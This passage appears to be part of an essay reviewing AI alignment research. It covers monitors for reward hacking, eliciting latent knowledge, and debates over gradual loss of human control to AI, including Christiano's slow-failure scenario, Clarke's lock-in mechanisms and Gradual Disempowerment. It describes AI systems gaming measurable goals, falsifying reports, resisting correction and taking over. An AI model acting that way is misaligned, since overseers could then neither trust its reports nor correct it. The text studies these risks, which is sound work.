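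Other researchers look inside models for signs of reward hacking. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) trains a monitor on two versions of a model, one trained only on examples of gaming and one trained on none, then tests it on versions trained on mixtures of gaming and other examples. Such a monitor depends on examples that people have already recognized as gaming. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) comes closer to distinguishing the diamond from the picture. Its probes are meant to track separately whether a model considers a solution correct and whether it expects the solution to score well. But the labels for these probes come from the same model's answers to questions, so dishonest answers might make the probes inaccurate.

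*Breaking Bad* (2026) examines what happens inside a model before it starts cheating. Without using any examples of cheating, the paper identifies an internal state that corresponds to a task going badly. The state grows stronger as failed attempts add up, and experiments that altered it showed that it contributes to reward hacking. An overseer could use this signal to decide which work to inspect, though a struggling model may still be working honestly.

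None of these studies gets a model to report tampering reliably in cases people can't check. But they show that a model's internal activity often contains useful evidence, at least when researchers know roughly what to look for.

### What a truthful AI would have to answer

Suppose researchers succeed and AI systems answer truthfully. Christiano and colleagues mainly want "narrow elicitation": truthful answers to questions that people already understand and that would have a clear answer for anyone who knew what was happening. The AI doesn't have to explain new concepts or settle borderline cases.

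For example, people might believe that miasma, or bad air, causes flu, while their AI knows about viruses. If a virus makes ten guests ill after a party, the AI can say that miasma was present without teaching them about viruses, because people use the word for a pattern that has a real cause. But if someone poisoned the guests, the AI should not blame miasma.

The reason things look normal matters here, as it does with the steady picture of the diamond. A camera may show happy people because they are happy, because it is pointed at a film, or because they are actors. In the last two cases, a truthful AI should at least say that the ordinary explanation is false.

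Christiano and colleagues think there is a good chance that this would be enough to use powerful AI safely. If AI systems keep people safe and give them room to grow wiser, people can leave the hardest questions about what they want to their future selves. Borderline cases shouldn't matter much either, because if it has become unclear whether people are alive and healthy, something has already gone wrong.

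Christiano and colleagues also sketch how answers to narrow questions could guide plans with distant effects. A person judges only the next 24 hours, by asking whether she would be fed and unharmed under each plan. She then picks who she would most like to hand her decisions to, either a future version of herself or another person. That person picks the next, and so on, and the AI predicts what the last person in the chain would think of each plan. Small errors could build up, but they point out that people already run this risk whenever they make choices that shape who they will become.

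Subtle manipulation is outside the scope of narrow elicitation. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" gives the example of a brilliantly designed ten-second advertisement that leads someone, five years later, to devote herself to making paperclips. She would see nothing wrong at any point. The paper tentatively proposes asking what she would have concluded after seeing other advertisements that she had no reason to prefer or avoid. If almost none of those versions of her are interested in paperclips, the AI should not count her enthusiasm as a sign of success. The paper leaves open whether an AI could answer such hypothetical questions.

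### Why true answers may not be enough

Whether society is doing well is a broader question than whether the diamond is there. Christiano and colleagues place "How good are the consequences?" far outside the scope of narrow elicitation. A truthful AI could tell the city's residents how much burglary and online fraud there is, but they would still have to weigh one against the other.

Breaking the large question into narrow ones helps only partly. Suppose all households start with the same income, then incomes rise by 2% for 70% of them and fall by 3% for the rest. Average income has risen by 0.5%, most households are better off, and three in ten are worse off. A government could publish the first two answers and never ask about the third. The public could get a misleading picture even though the AI had told no lies, so it also matters who may ask the questions and who sees the answers.

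Separate AI systems may also each have too little data to answer. If every ward in the earlier example had its own model, each model could truthfully report that a rise from 10 deaths to 12 was probably chance. A system with the records of all 20 wards could give a better answer. But combining the records of hospitals, banks and police forces would threaten privacy, and if every institution relied on the same system, its faults would cause errors in all of them. The combined records would also lack some of the fragments of knowledge Hayek described, because nobody had written them down.

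In the discussion of *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, a commenter raised a related problem about an AI that runs a power plant. People might measure the plant's output perfectly but can monitor only a small part of the world, so the AI could do harm elsewhere. One reply was that an AI would first have to act in the part it can reach, where its actions might have measurable effects. That is more plausible for one power plant than for thousands of systems across an economy, whose combined effects may cause harm even if nothing looks wrong around any single system.

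People may be unable to act alone on bad news, even when it is clear and complete. Suppose two competing companies each have a plan worth 10 to the company that carries it out. A truthful AI tells both that each plan adds a 5% chance of an accident that would cost them 120 each. Each plan therefore costs both companies an average of 6 each, whoever carries it out.

| | Company B holds back | Company B goes ahead |
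|---|---|---|
| Company A holds back | A gets 0, B gets 0 | A loses 6, B gains 4 |
| Company A goes ahead | A gains 4, B loses 6 | Both lose 2 |

Each company is better off by 4 if it goes ahead, whatever the other does. So both go ahead and lose 2, although both would have been better off if neither had. Neither has misunderstood anything or received a false report. In the Alignment Research Center's post, Christiano notes a similar danger when safety methods make AI systems less competitive, which could be catastrophic unless competitors coordinate.

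A fine of more than 4 for going ahead would make holding back the better choice for both companies. Truthful AI could make the fine easier to enforce if each company let inspectors question its AI systems about what the company was doing. The inspectors would need good reason to trust the answers, and somebody would need the power and, as in Gujarat, the will to impose the fine.

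## Slow decline in place of a single theft

The vault's owner can prevent a theft if the reporter tells her that a plan would leave the pedestal empty, because she can reject the plan and nobody can overrule her. A society declines gradually, faster for some people than for others, and many of them can feel it. People therefore have more chances to notice a decline than the owner has to notice a theft, but knowing about it may not be enough to stop it.

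A decline can continue because nobody notices it, because people notice but disagree about whether it is real or serious, or because they agree and still can't act. The vault story models only the failure to notice, since it has one evaluator, who has nobody to disagree with and a veto over every plan. For a society, the chance of correcting a decline is roughly

$$P(\text{notice}) \times P(\text{agree, once they notice}) \times P(\text{act, once they agree}).$$

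If these chances are 80%, 60% and 50%, people correct the decline 24% of the time. A perfect reporter that made them certain to notice would raise this to 30%. If the chance of being able to act were 5% instead of 50%, the same reporter would raise the rate of correction from 2.4% to 3%.

### Ten years of rising reports

Suppose true conditions in a country and the official reports of them both start at 100, and each year conditions fall by 2% while the reports rise by 2%.

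| Year | True conditions | Reports | Reports too high by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 0% |
| 1 | 98 | 102 | 4% |
| 3 | 94 | 106 | 13% |
| 5 | 90 | 110 | 22% |
| 10 | 82 | 122 | 49% |

After ten years the reports are about 50% too high, although nothing dramatic happened in any one year. How soon an outsider could discover this depends on what she compares. Suppose a researcher compares each year's report with her own measurement of true conditions, which has a typical error of 5 points. Her figure will be about 4 points below the report in the first year, which could easily be chance, and about 12 points below it in the third, which would be hard to explain by chance.

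If she compares only the change since last year, she will probably never find anything. The difference between two of her figures has a typical error of about 7 points, while the true and reported changes differ by only about 4 points in any year. Slow falsification is therefore easiest to find with a long series that starts before the falsification did. A statistics office that redefines its index in year five and resets everything to 100 removes most of the evidence, even if its reason was innocent.

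A slow decline also leaves time for repair, whereas the vault carries out its whole plan before anyone looks at the result. If people in this country learn the truth in the third year, conditions are still at 94, and improving them by 2% a year would restore them in about three years. If they learn it in the tenth year, recovery takes about ten more. This assumes that people can undo the damage as fast as it happened, which isn't true of an extinct species or of children who have already left a bad school.

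A faster decline is therefore easier to notice but leaves less time to fix. Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying “What failure looks like”*, suggests that people would have responded to climate change more readily if its effects had appeared faster. Clarke is unsure whether a faster decline would be better or worse with AI, but leans toward worse, because institutions move slowly even after they recognize a problem.

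### What people can tell for themselves

Some losses reach people directly, while others are invisible without a report.

| Loss | What one person can tell | What only a report can show |
|---|---|---|
| Food prices rise faster than wages | The weekly shop costs more | How much prices have risen across the country |
| Hospital waits get longer | How long she waited last time | Whether waits are getting longer in general |
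| Schools teach less | Little, until the children need what they missed | How pupils compare with those of ten years ago |
| Flood defenses weaken | Nothing until there is a flood | The condition of the walls |
| A pension fund runs short | Nothing until payments fall | Whether the fund can meet its promises |

Even a loss that people feel can be too gradual for one person to recognize. If hospital waits lengthen by 2% a year, they will be 22% longer after ten years. Someone who visits once a year, and whose waits ordinarily vary by 30%, couldn't tell the increase from bad luck.

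Declines are also uneven. Suppose conditions get worse by 10% a year for one-fifth of the population and don't change for anyone else. The average falls by 2% in the first year, as before. After ten years that fifth are at 35, the rest are still at 100, and the average is 87. The people at 35 noticed the decline from the start, without needing a survey. But the other four-fifths have seen no decline themselves, and they read in the reports that things have improved. The country would probably argue bitterly about whether there was a problem at all.

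A false figure doesn't show that conditions got worse. CompStat is a system that American police departments use to track crime and judge their officers. According to Clarke, who relies on a podcast, New York's reported crime rate in one year was down 80%, while officers said in interviews that the real fall was about 40%. If both numbers are right, the city had become much safer, but its police were still exaggerating the improvement.

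### How a decline can outlast its discovery

Clarke asked why people would not correct course in Christiano's 2019 story, in which measurable goals gradually replace the ones people care about. He lists five mechanisms that could lock in the decline. The last column of the table below matches them to the three failures, though Clarke does not separate the failures this way.

| Mechanism | How it works | What it prevents |
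|---|---|---|
| Short-term incentives | Anyone who gives up AI falls behind those who keep it | Acting |
| Regulatory capture | People who profit from the systems lobby against limits on them | Acting |
| Genuine ambiguity | Life really is better in some ways, and every clear statistic is rising | Agreeing |
| Dependency | People lose the skills they would need to replace the systems | Acting |
| Opposition | The systems make conditions look good, or resist attempts to change them | Noticing, or acting |

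When it is unclear whether all is well, the people who say it is have an advantage. They can cite figures for income, health and reported security, because the AI systems have been improving exactly those figures. People who disagree may have only a vague sense that life is not as good as it could be.

To illustrate dependency, Clarke imagines research showing that electricity will make the distant future worse. People would study changes to the grid, and some would try to discredit the research, but they would be unlikely to turn the power off. Even if everyone believed the finding, they could still depend on electricity too much to act on it.

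Clarke also cites climate change as a historical precedent. Scientists did not reach a consensus that human emissions were warming the climate until the 1990s, and some people still deny it. Companies that burn fossil fuels do better in the short term than those that stop, and five oil companies spent €251 million on lobbying the European Union between 2010 and the time Clarke wrote. Climate change is thus a real case of slow harm that continued after good measurements had revealed it, without anyone needing to falsify them.

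Clarke's closest parallel is the colonization of New Zealand. Māori chiefs sold land to the British in exchange for guns and tools. Trade made them better off at first, and tribes without guns suffered terribly in the wars that followed, so each chief had good reason to sell. In 1848 alone, the British bought over 30% of the country for about 225,000 New Zealand dollars in today's money. More settlers came, and when their interests and those of the Māori diverged, the British broke agreements, confiscated land and went to war. The early gains had made it hard to see where the sales were leading, and by the time it was obvious, the Māori had lost much of their power to resist. Clarke treats these cases as tentative evidence that lock-in is plausible. He chose them because they fit, and he suggests looking for cases in which the same mechanisms did not lead to lock-in.

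### Ngo's reasons to expect a correction

The AI researcher Richard Ngo finds Christiano's slow catastrophe very unlikely. By default, he expects that a technology's benefits will usually outweigh its harms and that people will tend to stop using it in ways that are bad for them. He admits that people often fail to stop, but because a catastrophe would do unprecedented harm, he expects unprecedented support for preventing it. He then disputes four steps in the argument of *What failure looks like*.

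First, Ngo doubts that a narrow AI system trained on a simple figure could plan well enough to hide its failures. A police system, for example, would have to keep surveys and studies from revealing them and overcome the people who objected. A system general enough to do this should also be able to learn vaguer and better goals, as people do from a few words of instruction. If it deceived people anyway, the danger would be the familiar one of an AI with its own goals, not a separate problem about measurement.

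Christiano replied that he had never meant narrow systems. In his story, the systems understand the world in detail, and people proceed by trial and error because they pick systems by their results without understanding how those systems work. Ngo later added a note saying that he had apparently misread Christiano and no longer fully endorsed his own criticism of the slow catastrophe, which includes all four objections. The other three objections seem to depend less on the misreading, though.

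The second objection is that institutions are under too little pressure to pursue measurable goals so ruthlessly. Ngo would be glad if public opinion had any reasonable influence on the police or the bureaucracy. He expects AI to make societies rich enough to tolerate a lot of inefficiency, and notes that governments already regulate banks and hospitals heavily to prevent much smaller harms. Christiano answered that his argument requires measurable goals to become easier to reach than other goals, so that the people and organizations pursuing them gain a growing share of resources. This could happen without fiercer competition. Ngo objected that a company that maximizes revenue growth may go bankrupt. But as Christiano pointed out, long-term wealth and survival are also measurable, so a company could pursue those instead.

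Ngo's third objection is that countries need not fear falling behind if they slow down. The United States did not seem to him very worried about China, and he thought a fierce rivalry would also give governments a reason to supervise their economies more closely. Christiano thought this fear was already a major concern for American policymakers, especially in defense. They disagree about whether people could act, because a government may understand the danger and still not act for fear of a rival.

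Finally, Ngo doubts that an automated economy would be too complex to correct, because people could track many more quantities than they can now and analyze them with better tools. He also sees no reason why millions of systems with different goals should push society in one direction, since their effects might mostly cancel out. Christiano argues that the direction comes from a growing share of resources going to those who pursue measurable goals, even if they agree on nothing else. That seems a good answer to the objection about canceling out but not to the one about tracking, since one accurate data series would be enough to expose the gap in the ten-year example.

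Later in the same exchange, Ngo and Christiano discussed whether such a series would stay accurate. Ngo distinguished measurements cheap enough to train an AI system on from more expensive ones that people use to judge it after deployment. He argued that a system trained on the cheap ones would not have learned to game the expensive ones, so people could rely on those to judge its work. Christiano expected the difference between the two to be much smaller. He thought developers could plausibly collect 10,000 past examples of plans that ran for a year, and would look for training methods that also produce good results on the expensive measurements. If he is right, a careful household survey stops being an outside check once officials start choosing AI systems by how well they do on it.

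The blog post *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* offers a historical objection. In the late 1940s the mathematician George Dantzig invented the simplex algorithm, a practical way to find the best solution to many planning problems. He later used it to plan his own diet, and told his wife to serve whatever the computer came up with. The first answer included 500 gallons of vinegar. He took vinegar off the list of foods, and the next answer included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more attempts he settled for a common-sense diet. Unlike the vault's owner, however, Dantzig could check each diet before eating it and could easily see what was wrong with it. He might have accepted a diet that got 2% worse every year.

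### Better reasoning and unstable outcomes

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, expected people to solve the problem of measurable goals more or less by default. To him, Christiano's argument seemed to assume that human reasoning stays as powerful as it is today, whereas people could use increasingly capable AI to reason better. When Ngo made a similar point, Christiano agreed that people might benefit enormously, but said that automated reasoning would benefit too, and human reasoning would still lose influence relative to it.

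Both can be right, because they are talking about different failures. People need reasoning good enough for the problem to notice a decline and agree about it, and Shah argues that AI could supply that reasoning. But they also need to be strong relative to any systems that oppose them in order to overrule those systems, and reasoning twice as well doesn't help much if the opposition has become ten times as capable. In a comment on Clarke's post, Shah himself named dependency and opposition as his main reasons for expecting lock-in.

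Shah also argued there that AI systems would still be replacing individual employees, not whole institutions, while people could still prevent the failure, so institutions might remain about as easy to understand as they are now. A commenter, Ofer, replied that replacing even one person can make decisions harder to explain. People can ask a newspaper editor why a story is on the front page, but it is much harder to find out why Facebook's algorithm showed someone a particular post.

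Carl Shulman doubted that a society would stay in a half-controlled state for long. He thought that if people had fairly well-aligned AI, they would immediately use it to build better-aligned AI and to undo harms such as manipulation by click-maximizing social media. They would lose nearly all control over the future if they had already lost the power to undo such harms. He allowed for one stable mixture, in which AI systems have taken over some countries, perhaps the United States and China, while people still control others, such as Japan.

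Christiano partly agreed, since he too expected a takeover to follow fairly soon. He later said a quiet loss of control might well end in something abrupt, unless people were too disorganized to put up a fight. But he did not think people would necessarily use the time they had to fix their AI systems. When a commenter asked why they couldn't keep working on alignment and replace the bad systems, he answered that they could keep trying and failing, perhaps because the problem was very hard or because a billion dollars a year went mostly to irrelevant research. He also found it quite plausible that large investment would begin only 5 to 10 years before AI made change explosively fast.

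If events move that quickly, ten years of steady 2% losses is a poor model of a decline driven by advanced AI. It better fits a ministry or a school system, where a bad practice can last through several governments without causing a crisis.

### Noticing without the power to respond

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of their society even if they saw it happening. It does not assume that any AI system plots against people or seizes power. It argues that economies and states are fairly responsive to people today because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and also because economies and states need them. About 60% of American national income pays for labor, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse an order.

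If AI does this work instead, institutions can prosper without serving people. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states funded by oil revenue, which depend less on taxes and tend to be less responsive to their citizens. Protest also loses force when a government can predict unrest and stop it early, and when strikes no longer halt work.

In the milder version of the scenario, people keep getting richer while their influence shrinks. Suppose households receive 80 of every 100 units of income. For twenty years the economy grows by 10% a year, mostly through work that AI systems do for one another, while household income grows by 3% a year. Household income ends up 81% higher, but its share of the total falls from 80% to 21%. Every published figure could be accurate, and few people would feel a loss. In the more extreme version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until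 many can't afford necessities. People would certainly notice, but by then they might have little bargaining power left.

According to the paper, people would "not necessarily" notice and coordinate. It focuses on how one remedy can weaken another. If AI takes most jobs, a government could tax the profits and support everyone who lost their income. That would keep people fed, but citizens who used to fund the state would now depend on it, so they would have less influence over the state just as they needed it more. A government that protected people from manipulative AI content would also gain power over what they read. Companies with growing profits would spend some of the money on lobbying and shaping public opinion.

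This is also why aligning individual AI systems isn't enough. One company's system cuts costs by replacing staff, another's helps it lobby for lower taxes, and a ministry's reduces the number of officials. Each does what its owner asked and could answer every question about its own work truthfully. Together, they leave citizens with less leverage over companies and the state, which nobody asked for. A solution to ELK would help people discover this, but would not restore their leverage.

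Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring human influence directly, for instance by tracking the share of output that comes from AI and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. Such figures would help people notice a decline in human influence and agree that it is happening. The researchers are less hopeful about stopping it. They think intervention is still possible, but say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan. Limits on AI would probably be stopgaps, since companies have more reason to get around a limit the more profit they lose to it, and a country that imposed one alone could fall behind. Their argument is based on incentives and historical comparisons, and they do not estimate how fast people would lose influence or how likely a permanent loss is.

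### Whether people would fight back

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticizes scenarios of this kind for leaving out much of how societies respond to technology. He argues that the two accounts he examines closely, one of them *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe feedback that worsens the danger but none that limits it, and that both treat people as onlookers. He wants scenarios to specify social mechanisms, the recurring processes through which people and institutions affect what a technology does.

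Organized resistance matters most here. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 American screenwriters went on strike partly over AI and demanded rules to protect their work. Jedlička adds that many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled professionals, who may organize better than earlier groups did. People also resist when they feel something is taking away their freedom, a response psychologists call reactance.

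Jedlička also expects countries to diverge. The European Union has stronger labor protections and stricter AI laws than the United States, and China's government keeps tight control over its companies, so he thinks a single, smooth, global loss of influence is unlikely. Resistance could also begin before the technology arrives. Customers who believe their bank will fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money, and a public that believes advanced AI is near may likewise act early enough to change or prevent its arrival. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a break in social life that the expectation of advanced AI causes before the technology appears.

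His criticism is stronger against the idea that nobody would notice or object than against the idea that objecting would fail, since by his own account the direct impact of the machine-breakers was often short-lived. Kulveit and colleagues pay more attention to countermeasures than he suggests. They discuss regulation, redistribution and stronger democratic institutions at some length, and argue that these may fail or backfire. But they say little about open conflict between people who want more AI and people who want less.

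Jedlička imagines such a conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose jobs and investments depend on AI, and radicals who have lost their work or their autonomy to it. Both groups would have noticed the change and would be fighting over whether it was a decline. The conflict could lead to new limits on AI, or to a crackdown that strengthened the existing order for decades. He grants that some paths may still end in the loss of human influence. Events might even follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest or revolution broke out, seemingly without warning.
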